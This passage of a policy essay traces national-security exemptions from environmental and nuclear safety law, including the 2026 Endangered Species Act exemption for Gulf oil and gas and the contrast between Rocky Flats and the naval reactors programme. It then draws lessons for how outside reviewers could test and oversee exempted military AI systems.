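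The finding about technology was even weaker. When the EPA tightened the limits on toxic metals from coal plants in 2024, it found that most plants already met them. The agency was also moving to repeal some of the rules, so the exemptions spared companies the cost of complying in the meantime. Environmental groups sued in Washington, but the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president's own decisions, which made the exemptions harder to challenge than if an agency had granted them.

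### The first security exemption under the Endangered Species Act

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids federal agencies to take or license actions likely to wipe out a protected species. Since 1978, a committee of senior officials, nicknamed the God Squad, has been able to grant exemptions. *When National Security Meets Endangered Species* (Kranz, 2026) explains that the committee ordinarily meets only to consider an application. It must weigh alternatives and require steps to reduce the damage. It had granted two exemptions before 2026.

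A separate clause states that the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the defense secretary finds it necessary for national security. Congress did not define national security or specify what the finding must contain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). The clause, which nobody had used, is in effect self-judging, since the secretary decides when it applies.

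Pete Hegseth used the national-security exemption on 13 March 2026 for oil and gas production in the Gulf of Mexico. Government biologists had concluded a year earlier that ships serving the industry were likely to jeopardise the Rice's whale, of which about 51 remain. They had proposed measures to keep ships from striking the whales rather than a halt to drilling, and the companies were following those measures. But environmental groups were suing to overturn the biologists' opinion as too lenient, and Hegseth feared that production would stop if the groups won.

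His argument about oil was serious. He pointed to Iran's attempts to block shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, PBS reported, and some military bases get their fuel directly from Gulf refineries. But he admitted that production faced no immediate halt. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* quotes his view that it was necessary to "eliminate the threat of vacatur, rather than waiting" for it. Earthjustice's *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections*, from a group that represents some of the plaintiffs, adds that officials had not denied any permit because of the act. As with the sonar, the danger was that a court might order restrictions later. When judges overturned an earlier opinion in 2024, they delayed the effect of their ruling until a new opinion was ready, and production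 never stopped.

The committee met on 31 March and voted unanimously for the exemption. Members generally said they had no discretion to refuse. The meeting lasted about fifteen minutes, according to Particle.news' *Conservation Groups Take Gulf ESA Exemption to D.C. Appeals Court*. The exemption covers all current leases and any issued through 2029, and a lease can last forty years (Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities*, 2026). The committee ordered the existing protections for whales to continue, but it is unclear who could enforce them now that the Endangered Species Act no longer applies. The Marine Mammal Protection Act still applies, and Noe, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas*, warn their oil-industry clients that it has no equivalent exemption.

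No court has yet ruled on whether the exemption is legal. A judge refused to block the committee's meeting, and in June another dismissed the old lawsuit over the biologists' opinion because the exemption had left nothing to decide. The Department of Justice's *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint* (2026) argued that only appeals courts may review the committee, and on 23 November a judge dismissed one coalition's challenge on that ground (*Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction*, 2026). Another coalition has petitioned the D.C. Circuit directly. Trump has told the committee to meet every quarter, according to NRDC, which is also suing.

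Judges have been less patient when the administration cited security to stop energy projects. Law360's *Feds' Wind Farm National Security Claim Faces Skepticism* reports that several judges rejected its reasons for halting offshore wind farms, and some doubted its good faith. This may be partly because a developer with a half-built wind farm can show its losses immediately, while lawyers suing to protect whales must first establish which court should hear their case.

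### What exempt agencies did well

The early defenders of exemption for the weapons plants had good reasons. During the Second World War, engineers built Hanford's first reactor in less than a year, and a licensing process could have delayed it. Nobody outside the programme then knew enough to inspect the reactor. Secrecy mattered too, since the 1949 iodine release was an attempt to learn how much an enemy's emissions reveal about its plutonium production. These reasons had weakened by the 1970s, when the country had a civilian nuclear regulator with its own experts and the plants had problems, such as leaking drums of oil, that were unrelated to any war effort.

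The naval reactors programme is the best evidence that an exempt agency can be safe. Admiral Hyman Rickover built it from the late 1940s, and it still designs, runs and disposes of the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. It does not need licences from the civilian regulator, and Congress excluded it from the safety board's jurisdiction. By its own count, its ships have operated for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. GAO auditors examined its land-based sites in 1991 and found no significant safety deficiencies.

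Rickover gave one organisation responsibility for a reactor's whole life, chose and trained its officers strictly, and insisted that they report small faults. His successors serve eight-year terms, long enough to answer for their decisions. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the navy began a related programme called SUBSAFE, which requires engineers independent of the builder to certify every part that keeps the sea out. From 1915 to 1963, the navy lost a submarine outside combat about every three years. It has lost one since then, the *Scorpion*, which had not completed the certification.

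Rocky Flats and the submarine fleet belonged to overlapping bureaucracies and handled similar materials, so exemption alone cannot explain why Rocky Flats failed. Their incentives differed. A submarine's crew sleeps a few yards from the reactor, and a single accident could have closed foreign ports to the fleet. Managers at Rocky Flats had production quotas to meet, and much of the plutonium that escaped drifted onto other people's land.

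### How far the precedents apply to AI

By that reasoning, security agencies are most likely to test an AI system properly if its failure would hurt them first. An air force will want to know whether software can land its aircraft. An intelligence service loses much less when its face-recognition system flags an innocent traveller, and it may never learn of the mistake. Legislators who want to exempt some military AI from outside testing could start with systems whose failure would hurt the military first, and require a separate certifying office like SUBSAFE's.

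Outsiders would find it harder to detect a faulty classified AI model than plutonium contamination. Scientists could take soil from a public road near Rocky Flats, but a faulty classified model leaves nothing for an outsider to sample. Outside examiners therefore need a legal right to enter the agency and inspect the system. The safety board's experience suggests that the law should also specify what happens if the board's seats are vacant. A statute could pass the board's powers to its staff, or suspend the agency's exemption until the president nominates members.

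In other ways AI is easier to inspect than nuclear weapons plants were. An examiner can run a copy of a model thousands of times in a secure room without interrupting military work, whereas nobody could start a plutonium fire as a test. Agencies can also replace a bad model in days, while the cleanup at Hanford will take decades more. Hanford's half-trillion-dollar bill is therefore a poor guide to the harm an AI exemption would do, except where a system kills people or its weights escape.

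Time limits also need adjusting for AI. A two-year exemption is short for a power plant but may last longer than a model is in use. Even the one-year waivers in the 2024 American framework for security agencies could have outlasted the version they covered. An AI waiver should end on its expiry date or when the agency installs a new version, whichever comes first. But a claim that no adequate technology exists is more believable for AI, because engineers have reliable filters for smokestacks but no settled test for whether a model will behave in combat as it did in the laboratory.

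The precedents are less useful for misuse because attackers, unlike pollution, can adapt to the rules. A hostile government that learned how an agency tests its models could look for attacks the tests miss. Security agencies know more about such attackers than a civilian regulator does, which is a reason to include their experts in the review, but that knowledge would not have justified exempting the Gulf's oil tankers from watching for whales.
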